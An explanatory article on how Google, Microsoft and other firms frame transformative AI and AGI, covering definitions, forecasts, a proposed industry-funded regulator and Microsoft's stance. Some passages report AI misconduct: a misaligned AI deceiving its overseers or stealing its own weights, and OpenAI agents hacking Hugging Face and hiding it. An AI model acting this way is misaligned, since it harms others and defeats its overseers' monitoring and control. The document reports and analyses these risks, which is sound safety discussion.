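# How large technology companies describe and respond to transformative AI

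## What does it mean for a company to treat AI as transformative?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several of the companies with the most money to build it had large businesses before they took it up: Google in search, Microsoft in office software, Meta in social media, Amazon in retail, Apple in phones, Nvidia in chips, and SpaceX in rockets. So did China's large internet groups. Some of their leaders present advanced AI as the next product in a long line, others present it as a break in human history, and several do both, depending on the audience. These descriptions also matter outside the companies, because the companies write the safety rules for their own models and lobby governments about the rules for other developers.

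### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects, while "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) describes it by its ability. The French technology site Developpez, in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), gives the usual definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks and can apply what it learns in one field to another. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A large collection of narrow systems might transform the economy without any one of them being AGI, and an AGI would not be transformative if nobody used it.

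Companies define AGI differently, and the threshold can vary even within one company. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and is its chief AGI scientist. He uses the term "minimal AGI", which Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) describes as AI that handles standard human cognitive tasks. In September 2026, Google DeepMind opened a think tank, the DeepMind Institute, with Legg as one of its three directors. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* reports that the directors think AI still lacks the consistency and creativity of full AGI, but expect those gaps to close soon.

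A model could draft contracts, plan journeys and write working code about as well as a competent adult, but still fail an easy question now and then and never have an original scientific idea. Its maker could use the same test scores to claim AGI under the minimal definition or deny it under the full one. Legg can use both terms without contradiction because they mark two stages of the same progression. But if a press release uses only the term "AGI", readers have to guess which stage it means, and the company has an incentive to choose the convenient one, setting a low bar when it is recruiting or raising money and a high one when it wants to calm a regulator.

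Some leaders have dealt with this by dropping the term "AGI", and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed economic growth as the test instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a better definition would make the term useful. They argue the concept is so imprecise that people may not be able to tell whether somebody has built AGI, even after the fact.

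### The normal technology view

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers the best-known alternative to talk of superintelligence. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. In this view, AI is powerful, even transformative, but subject to the delays that held those technologies back and open to the same kinds of human control.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for a World Bank conference, starts by separating invention from adoption and describes four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users then learn what to do with it, for instance by writing simple apps of their own. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt to the product. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in the first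 does not lift the limits on the other three.

Factory electrification is the classic case. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity because owners had installed them in factories laid out for steam. The gains came once owners redesigned the factory floor and retrained their workers. Self-driving cars show a different limit. Developers must accumulate safe miles on real roads before they are allowed to expand, and more computing power does not speed up that process. The essay's general rule, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes in his summary, is that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change."

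Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a couple of years, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that access is a poor measure of use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are fair evidence about the period they cover, but they are old for this field and predate companies' serious use of AI agents for long tasks, so they are weak evidence about the pace of adoption in late 2026.

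Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and AI to divide the work, with people keeping control and spending more of their time exercising it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in who may deploy it, what it may access and who is responsible for any damage it causes, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that keeping AI under control does not look especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough, even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

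According to the guide, the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and a reader can accept one without the other. This distinction helps explain how a company can plan for slow, ordinary adoption among its customers and still regard a future model as dangerous without contradicting itself.

### Is it still "normal" if it can run a company?

Critics object that the AI systems Narayanan and Kapoor accept as possible would be nothing like a normal technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives being able to delegate most of their big decisions to AI advisers. The post argues that a system that could make most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple would have to reason roughly as generally as a person, and would therefore be AGI or close to it. Comparing AI to the Industrial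 Revolution would then understate the change. When machines replaced muscle, people moved into work that needed brains, but it is unclear where they would move if AI could do that work too.

A commenter under the post gave a decent answer. A chief executive might rely on many narrow tools, none of them generally intelligent. The commenter conceded that Narayanan does expect general systems eventually, but later than most forecasters think and only after long use in the real world. According to the commenter, Narayanan also said he would change his mind if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

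Narayanan and Kapoor reply that by "normal" they never meant mundane or predictable. They say they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if they had thought it would convey the contrast with superintelligence. They expect AI's impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

This settles the disagreement about the word but not the one about substance. The critics' main worry is that a sufficiently capable system would itself speed up the slow stages by redesigning the factory, retraining the staff and drafting the new regulations. The two computer scientists deny that capability alone could do this. They point to American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. That is a good example of an institution resisting a better tool. It is harder to say whether an institution would resist a competitor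 run entirely by AI, and there is no historical precedent to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is most vulnerable on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival scenario *AI 2027*, treats it as the crux of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because outside bottlenecks would remain. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it, but they conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. A year later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited "self-improvement" for his lab's recent jump in capability, in an interview that Morris reports in Arabic in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. Kavukcuoglu added that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. An executive's remark during a product launch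 is weak evidence that anyone has achieved recursive self-improvement, but it does mean that the possibility raised in the footnote is no longer discussed only as a hypothetical.

A technology can be both "transformative" and "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, so an executive who makes the same comparison has not taken a side. The camps disagree about whether AI could advance faster than the institutions around it can adapt, and whether people could lose the ability to stop it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the rebuttal's author admits to the same wish. Companies that sell AI have that motive to believe the essay, as well as a commercial one.

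### The companies and their labs

Most of these companies work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in an in-house lab. The labs changed a good deal in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, and Hassabis became the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

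Mustafa Suleyman, the third DeepMind founder, heads Microsoft AI. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026, *Microsoft 2.5*) that the long-term mission is self-sufficiency. The company trained its newest base model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia chips over 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, now belongs to SpaceX, and some outlets call the combined business SpaceXAI.

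| Company | In-house lab | Leader | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of the lab; Demis Hassabis, chair | Gemini, in versions called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |
| Microsoft | Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman, head of the lab | MAI family; MAI-Base-2 still in post-training in October 2026 |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, company chief executive | Muse |
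| Amazon | Amazon AGI | Andy Jassy, company chief executive | Nova |
| Nvidia | Nvidia Research | Jensen Huang, company chief executive | Nemotron |
| SpaceX | xAI | Elon Musk, company chief executive | Grok |

Apple builds models mainly for features on its own devices. The large Chinese companies each have their own model family: Qwen at Alibaba, Doubao at ByteDance, Hunyuan at Tencent and Ernie at Baidu.

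### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, shows how the companies' leaders divided over the danger of AI. In a single sentence, the American non-profit called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hassabis, Legg and Lila Ibrahim, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, chief AGI scientist and chief operating officer, and dozens of the lab's researchers. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, signed from Google itself. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer, signed from Microsoft. Suleyman signed as head of Inflection AI, the start-up he ran before Microsoft hired him.

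The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointedly noted that leaders from Meta had not signed the statement. The several hundred names on display include neither Zuckerberg nor Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They also don't include Jassy, Cook, Huang or Musk, or the chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Nadella and Sundar Pichai. At Microsoft and Google, the people closest to the research signed, but the executives who answer to shareholders did not.

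Further down, the list includes a marketing-science director at Meta, a research scientist at ByteDance and two co-founders of xAI. Musk did not announce xAI until July 2023, so the co-founders either signed later or updated their titles.

Not signing proves little by itself. Two months earlier, Musk had signed a different open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so his absence here hardly means he thought the risk was imaginary. Signing is also only modest evidence, because it committed nobody to spend, publish or stop anything.

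### Four kinds of evidence

*Public statements* show what a leader wants a particular audience to believe. They are informative mostly when the same person tells two audiences different things or changes the story over time. They cannot show what the leader privately believes, and often they cannot establish that the claim is true. For example, in October 2026 Suleyman told Microsoft staff that the company's new base model was stronger than the one beneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The comparison Microsoft announced the same day covered only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Suleyman's claim may well be true, but it rests on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

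A company's spending is harder to fake than its statements. Morris recounts that investors took half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's market value in one day when it held to a plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. A company that accepts losses like that expects something large from AI. What it expects is less clear, because a data centre that could train a superintelligence can also serve advertisements or be rented to cloud customers. The spending is therefore consistent with a belief in either AGI or steadily growing demand for software.

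*Binding rules and contracts* record what a company thought worth fixing in writing. According to Exame, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026, and it gives Microsoft a now non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft evidently wanted years of access to the best models, whatever its own lab produced. But a contract also reflects bargaining power, and the parties can renegotiate it. Filings to investors deserve more trust than speeches because securities law punishes misleading filings, but for the same reason lawyers pad them with remote risks. A frontier safety framework sets out a company's published rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities. The company can change these rules where no law backs them, even though they look binding.

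*Conduct under pressure* means what a company does when caution would mean giving up a launch, losing a customer or falling behind competitors. It is the best evidence of the four because the company's choice has consequences for it that others can see. Such evidence is scarce, though, and outsiders usually see what the company did but not why. A lab may delay a model because testing revealed something dangerous, or simply because the model was not good enough to sell.

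## How do Google and Google DeepMind speak of AGI?

Google talks about advanced AI in terms of both products and AGI, and it did both in its announcements of 5 August 2026. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cited strong demand for Gemini models and a Gemini app with more than 950 million monthly users, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). On the same day Demis Hassabis, who was handing over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind, wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand". In his note to staff, reported by Nolan, he added that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity.

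Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete, which is not specific to AGI and could equally describe its position in search or phones. His figure of 950 million users is evidence that the technology has spread, while Hassabis was talking about AGI, which concerns ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explain that broad ability alone does not change a society. A general-purpose technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions that build on it.

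### From research lab to product division

AGI was DeepMind's aim from the start. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 at which Hassabis, then 34, introduced his subject as "different approaches to building" AGI, hesitating before he named it. Google bought the lab in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Google also reportedly promised an ethics board, which would be an unusual request to make of the buyer of an ordinary software firm.

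In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In his published note on the merger, he announced a scientific board to oversee research and a vice-president of product on his leadership team. The merged lab kept the founders' language, and in early 2026 it still wrote on its website that AI, "and ultimately" AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

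The reshuffle of August 2026 separated the two roles again. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs model development, research and the Gemini app. He is a senior vice-president who reports to Pichai, and does not have Hassabis's old title of chief executive. Hassabis, the executive who talks most about AGI, no longer decides what the lab ships. He works on long-term strategy and spends more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nolan describes the reshuffle as the formal end of a shift that had already begun.

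It was Kavukcuoglu who credited "self-improvement" for the lab's recent progress, so he does not speak only about products. But the lab is under commercial pressure. In August its next flagship model was months late, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to co-found a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Alphabet as a founding investor. He told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that may not serve the company's purest financial interests.

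### A grid for grading AI

Google and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, define AGI slightly differently. On its corporate blog, Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Hassabis says "all", including creativity at the level of Einstein or Picasso. Google could therefore announce AGI years before a system met Hassabis's definition.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. Shane Legg is a co-author of the paper, which was first posted in November 2023. The grid's rows grade performance, mostly by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

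| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Imagen, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
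| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, gets the highest grade for narrow systems because it does only that task and no person can match it. Morris and colleagues grade systems on what they can do, not how they do it, so whether a machine "really" understands doesn't affect its grade. They also don't require a machine to have a body, although physical skills would make it more general.

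Gemini now belongs in the general column, since the same family of models writes code, summarises email and works through mathematics. Its row is harder to choose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the systems of about 2024 no higher than Emerging, but that grade is two years old. The Gemini models of late 2026 very probably beat the median skilled adult on a wide range of written work, so Competent is the fairest placement. Expert would be hard to defend while Hassabis still lists memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems.

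This placement is a judgement, because measuring a percentile would require giving a sample of skilled adults the same tasks as the machine. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing benchmarks do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The paper proposes a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI would have to match, as a first step towards tests that fill these gaps.

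According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid's columns treat generality as a yes-or-no property. They proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. On the original grid, a model that handles only office work and one that can also run a laboratory might both count as "general".

The grid's labels can also mislead. By its wording, the ChatGPT of 2023 was already an "Emerging AGI". Legg evidently had a higher row in mind when he told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, a remark reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

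### What the safety researchers assume

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the grid to decide what to prepare for. The paper has thirty authors from Google DeepMind, including Legg. They plan for Level 4, an AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They consider only harms grave enough to "significantly harm humanity". Nobody can wait for such a harm and then learn from it, so researchers have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the danger.

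The plan depends on four assumptions:

- No human ceiling. The authors see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at the human level. People alone could not supervise a system much more capable than they are, so the plan uses AI to help with the supervision.
- Short timelines are possible. The authors are highly uncertain, but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to the way they already train models.
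- Progress may accelerate. AI that automates research could produce more and better AI, which would automate still more research. People would then have little time to notice problems, and AI might have to take on some of the safety work.
- Progress is roughly continuous. General ability will not leap far ahead when the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually.

Another assumption is that the current way of building AI will continue, which Samuel Albanie, a co-author, discussed with Filan (2025) in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

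The last two items on the list are compatible because continuity concerns how ability grows relative to inputs, while acceleration concerns how fast it grows over time. Suppose a model improves by one step each time research effort doubles. If AI researchers cut the doubling time from a year to a month, progress becomes twelve times as fast, but each step stays the same size. A safety team can still test the model after every step and find out what has gone wrong, but it has a month to fix the problem instead of a year.

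*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". The alarm is reasonable, because the strategy of testing, learning and adjusting depends on that assumption. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if AI jumped in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They offer the reassurance that progress has not looked like that so far.

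These assumptions differ sharply from the view of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks in the outside world to remain even if AI starts to improve itself, while Shah and colleagues consider a runaway feedback loop plausible enough to plan for. Other researchers at Google DeepMind therefore share Hassabis's belief that AI may break with earlier technologies.

Shah and colleagues then sort the dangers into four areas by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the AI to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checks. Mistakes involve no bad intent. An AI running a power grid might burn out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks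 come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any single one of them would not have prevented the harm. The four areas do not cover every danger, and they can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

The researchers plan only for misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and think structural risks need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. They rely on keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors to prevent misuse, which is the purpose of the lab's Frontier Safety Framework. They want two defences against misalignment. The first is better training, with AI helping people to evaluate AI. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second is to monitor the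 finished model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee nobody fully trusts.

In a comment on *Google DeepMind*, an Alignment Forum post about the paper, one reader praised the plan but thought the real constraint was whether the leadership would accept moderately costly safety measures. The reader thought the same of Anthropic. This is one person's opinion, but the paper gives no reason to dismiss it, since it calls its approach exploratory and a research plan cannot bind the executives who set budgets and launch dates.

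### Hassabis's forecasts

The safety researchers' date of 2030 was at the early end of the range Hassabis gave in December 2025, when he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, possibly sooner. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expected it in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Between the midpoints of his December and October ranges, his expected date moved about four years earlier in ten months.

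Accounts of the steps in between differ, though they agree on the direction. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* notes that the magazine gave his earlier estimate for 2026 as three to five years, while other outlets cite longer estimates.

Hassabis's quoted explanation is only "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. He described today's agents as a kind of practice run for AGI, but the link between agents and his new date is the outlet's interpretation.

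In January 2026, Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. The missing capabilities he named were continual learning, which would let a model go on learning after its training ends, better memory, and better long-term planning. He said large models would certainly be a key component of AGI, but that it was an open question whether they would be the only one. In April he gave a similar list to the start-up investor Y Combinator, and added that models still reason inconsistently, since they can solve hard mathematical problems and then make basic errors of logic.

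In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to a gap between Hassabis's criteria for AGI and his predicted date for it. At Davos in January, Hassabis said an AGI would have to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and control a body as well as an athlete does. He said current systems were "nowhere near". A few months later, at Stanford, he gave a date of 2030, "plus or minus a year". Marcus accepts the January definition and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade.

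Marcus is right that the change needs explaining. Hassabis has not lowered his standard for AGI. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If AGI needed two breakthroughs in January, either somebody has since made them or Hassabis now thinks it needs less, and his published remarks do not make clear which. But this does not show that Marcus's own forecast is right. Hassabis's forecast could be correct even though he has not explained it, and agents did improve a great deal in those months.

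Hassabis's forecasts are partly advocacy, which is another reason to treat the dates with care. Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, though he may believe all of it. His forecasts are also now close to that of his co-founder Shane Legg, who explained in an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, why he expected AGI around 2028. But Legg also uses a lower bar that he calls "minimal AGI", so the two may not be forecasting the same thing.

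### A standards body that the industry would fund

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026 on what he wants governments to do, Hassabis compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and says that even the internet was not on that scale. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to show how slowly a great invention spreads. Hassabis instead expects "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", which would compress a century of upheaval into about a decade. He argues that people can solve the technical risks if they give themselves time, but that the commercial and geopolitical race leaves them too little. His own lab's safety paper had set aside this kind of structural risk as too big for one developer to address.

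Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body for frontier models, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It is funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The AI body would also get most of its money from the industry, because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, should hold a majority on the board, with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers in the other seats. He hoped the body would be working before the end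 of the year.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", wherever it was made and whether or not its weights were open. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. The body would refresh the tests perhaps every quarter. It would develop them with the labs at first, but later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

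At first, labs would submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Some press accounts reported this as at least 30 days, a much stricter rule. Under Hassabis's wording, a lab could submit its model a week before launch and still comply. The tests would become compulsory for the American market once the procedure had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis gives no date for this and does not say who would decide. Because the scheme centres on release, a lab could use a powerful model internally for months, including to build the next one, before the testers saw it.

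Rival lab chiefs differ mainly over who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that can block models from the first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an American-led international forum like the nuclear watchdog. Hassabis's proposal would initially place the fewest demands on the industry, which may explain its popularity. Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA.

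An obvious objection is that the labs would be paying their own examiner. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, looks at how this arrangement has worked in finance. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokers "restricted". It gave no firm that label in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it.

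Hassabis's plan partly answers this with an independent majority on the board, secret tests and encouragement for outside auditors. These would help if the board also had secure funding. A lab that contributes a large share of the budget has influence even without a vote, and the plan does not say how the body would set or collect its fees. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, accepted the case for a voluntary start but told Kahn's readers that the plan lacked independent audits of whether companies meet the rules and a precise timetable for making those rules compulsory.

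In October Hassabis said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The week before, he reportedly warned in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years. The Free Press Journal finds the two statements hard to reconcile. The July plan suggests how he does so. He wants experts to write the tests and revise them as the technology changes, and he would make the tests binding only after they have worked.

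### The DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind opened a think tank in September 2026 that publishes essays about a world with AGI. Legg, its managing editor, directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. In their launch essay, the three use Hassabis's strict definition of AGI. They name cyberattacks and biological threats as present concerns, and also raise the possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems".

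In the first essays, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI might cause, and Stephen Cave argues for a cautious utopianism informed by the disasters of the twentieth century. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the 2025 safety paper, want developers to preserve the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer, because people can read it for signs of scheming. The collection also includes Hassabis's July essay.

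A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's website describes its essays as conversation starters that reflect their authors' ideas and should not be taken as Google's official view. This is sensible for a research forum, since few scholars would contribute if lawyers had to approve every sentence. The directors also expect contributors to disagree with one another.

The rule is more awkward for the directors, because Hassabis is Alphabet's chief scientist and Manyika is one of Google's most senior executives. They can warn the public about losing control of AI under the DeepMind name, and Google can tell an investor or a regulator that it never took that position. Hassabis's July essay is ambiguous in the same way. Axios called it a personal manifesto, but he signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind and had spent months briefing the Trump administration on the plan. Google itself took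 a partly similar position on its corporate blog in 2025, writing that AGI could arrive "within the coming years" and would need responsible development. It did not mention a race, a slowdown or a test that a model must pass before Google may sell it.

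## How does Microsoft reconcile its doubts about AGI with its pursuit of superintelligence?

Microsoft's best-known doubts about AGI and its plan to build superintelligence come from different executives. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nine months later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, set up a superintelligence team. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nadella objects more to companies announcing that they have reached AGI than to powerful AI itself. A contract with OpenAI had also given Microsoft its own reasons to dislike the term.

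### Ten per cent growth as the test

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it is "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for labs to claim they have achieved AGI. Benchmark hacking usually means tuning a model to score well on a test without making it better at the work the test represents. The subtitle of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella* sums up his position as "AGI is not the real benchmark: 10% economic growth is." According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, he pointed to growth of about 2% in developed countries as a sign that AI had not yet transformed their economies.

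Growth compounds, so the difference between 2% and 10% is larger than it sounds. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2% and a little over 7 at 10%. By the time the slower economy had doubled once, the faster one would be about 28 times its original size. China grew at close to 10% for some three decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, which a country at the technological frontier cannot do.

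Nadella's test of 10% economic growth measures AI by its effects, as the term "transformative AI" does. Growth at that rate would be faster than any during the Industrial Revolution, so he can find talk of AGI silly and still expect a great deal from the technology.

Nadella's test is a good check on hype because companies choose which benchmark scores to publish, while GDP is calculated by national statisticians who have no stake in any model. A multinational can make a small country's GDP jump by moving its patents there, but no company can double the world's output in seven years by rearranging its accounts. A model that passes every exam but is little use at work would also rightly fail the test.

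The test is much worse as a warning. Suppose AI doubles the output of a sector that makes up a tenth of the economy in five years, while the rest keeps growing at 2% a year. That would be an upheaval for people working in the sector, but the whole economy would grow at only about 3.6% a year. For growth to reach 10%, AI would have to change most sectors at once, so companies would already have installed it nearly everywhere by the time the test was met.

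Some dangerous abilities might never show up in economic growth. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called it "a warning shot" in a Reuters interview carried in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. An attack like that doesn't require wide adoption of AI or any increase in economic output. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adapt slowly, an AI as capable as any person could also exist for decades before growth reached 10%. Nadella proposed his test as a measure of economic value, not as a safety rule, and it is sensible for an investor. But a government that waited for 10% growth would learn of a dangerous capability long after people had begun using it.

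### Who keeps the value?

Nadella has continued to describe AI in terms of what people can do with it. He told Patel that AI could be a "cognitive amplifier" for bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the limits on how much a person can remember and work through. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, quotes the remark and concludes that Nadella does not expect AGI any time soon. It also says he was politely sceptical when Patel asked whether he believed the labs' projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2027–28.

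Nadella sounds doubtful about the term "AGI", but Microsoft has prepared for more than modest demand. For the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he showed Patel around Fairwater 2, one of several linked data centres that will together have more than two gigawatts of capacity. The title is the podcast's, and data centres alone are ambiguous evidence of a belief in AGI, but Microsoft is still building for the possibility.

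Nadella consistently argues that the value of AI should spread well beyond the companies that make the models. The opposite could happen if a single model learned every job from the customers who used it and pooled what it learned. A law firm and an insurer, for example, would both pay to use the model while teaching it the knowledge that made them hard to replace. The model's owner could then sell legal advice and insurance itself, taking much of both industries' business. Microsoft would be exposed too, since its office software and cloud would become little more than a way to reach another company's model.

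Nadella's remedy is for each firm to have its own "continuous learning loop" and put its knowledge into models it controls. He set this out in a September 2026 post on X, where he also welcomed "deliberate pacing" of AI development. According to the Free Press Journal, he wanted open and closed models to coexist and the gains to spread across countries, communities and companies.

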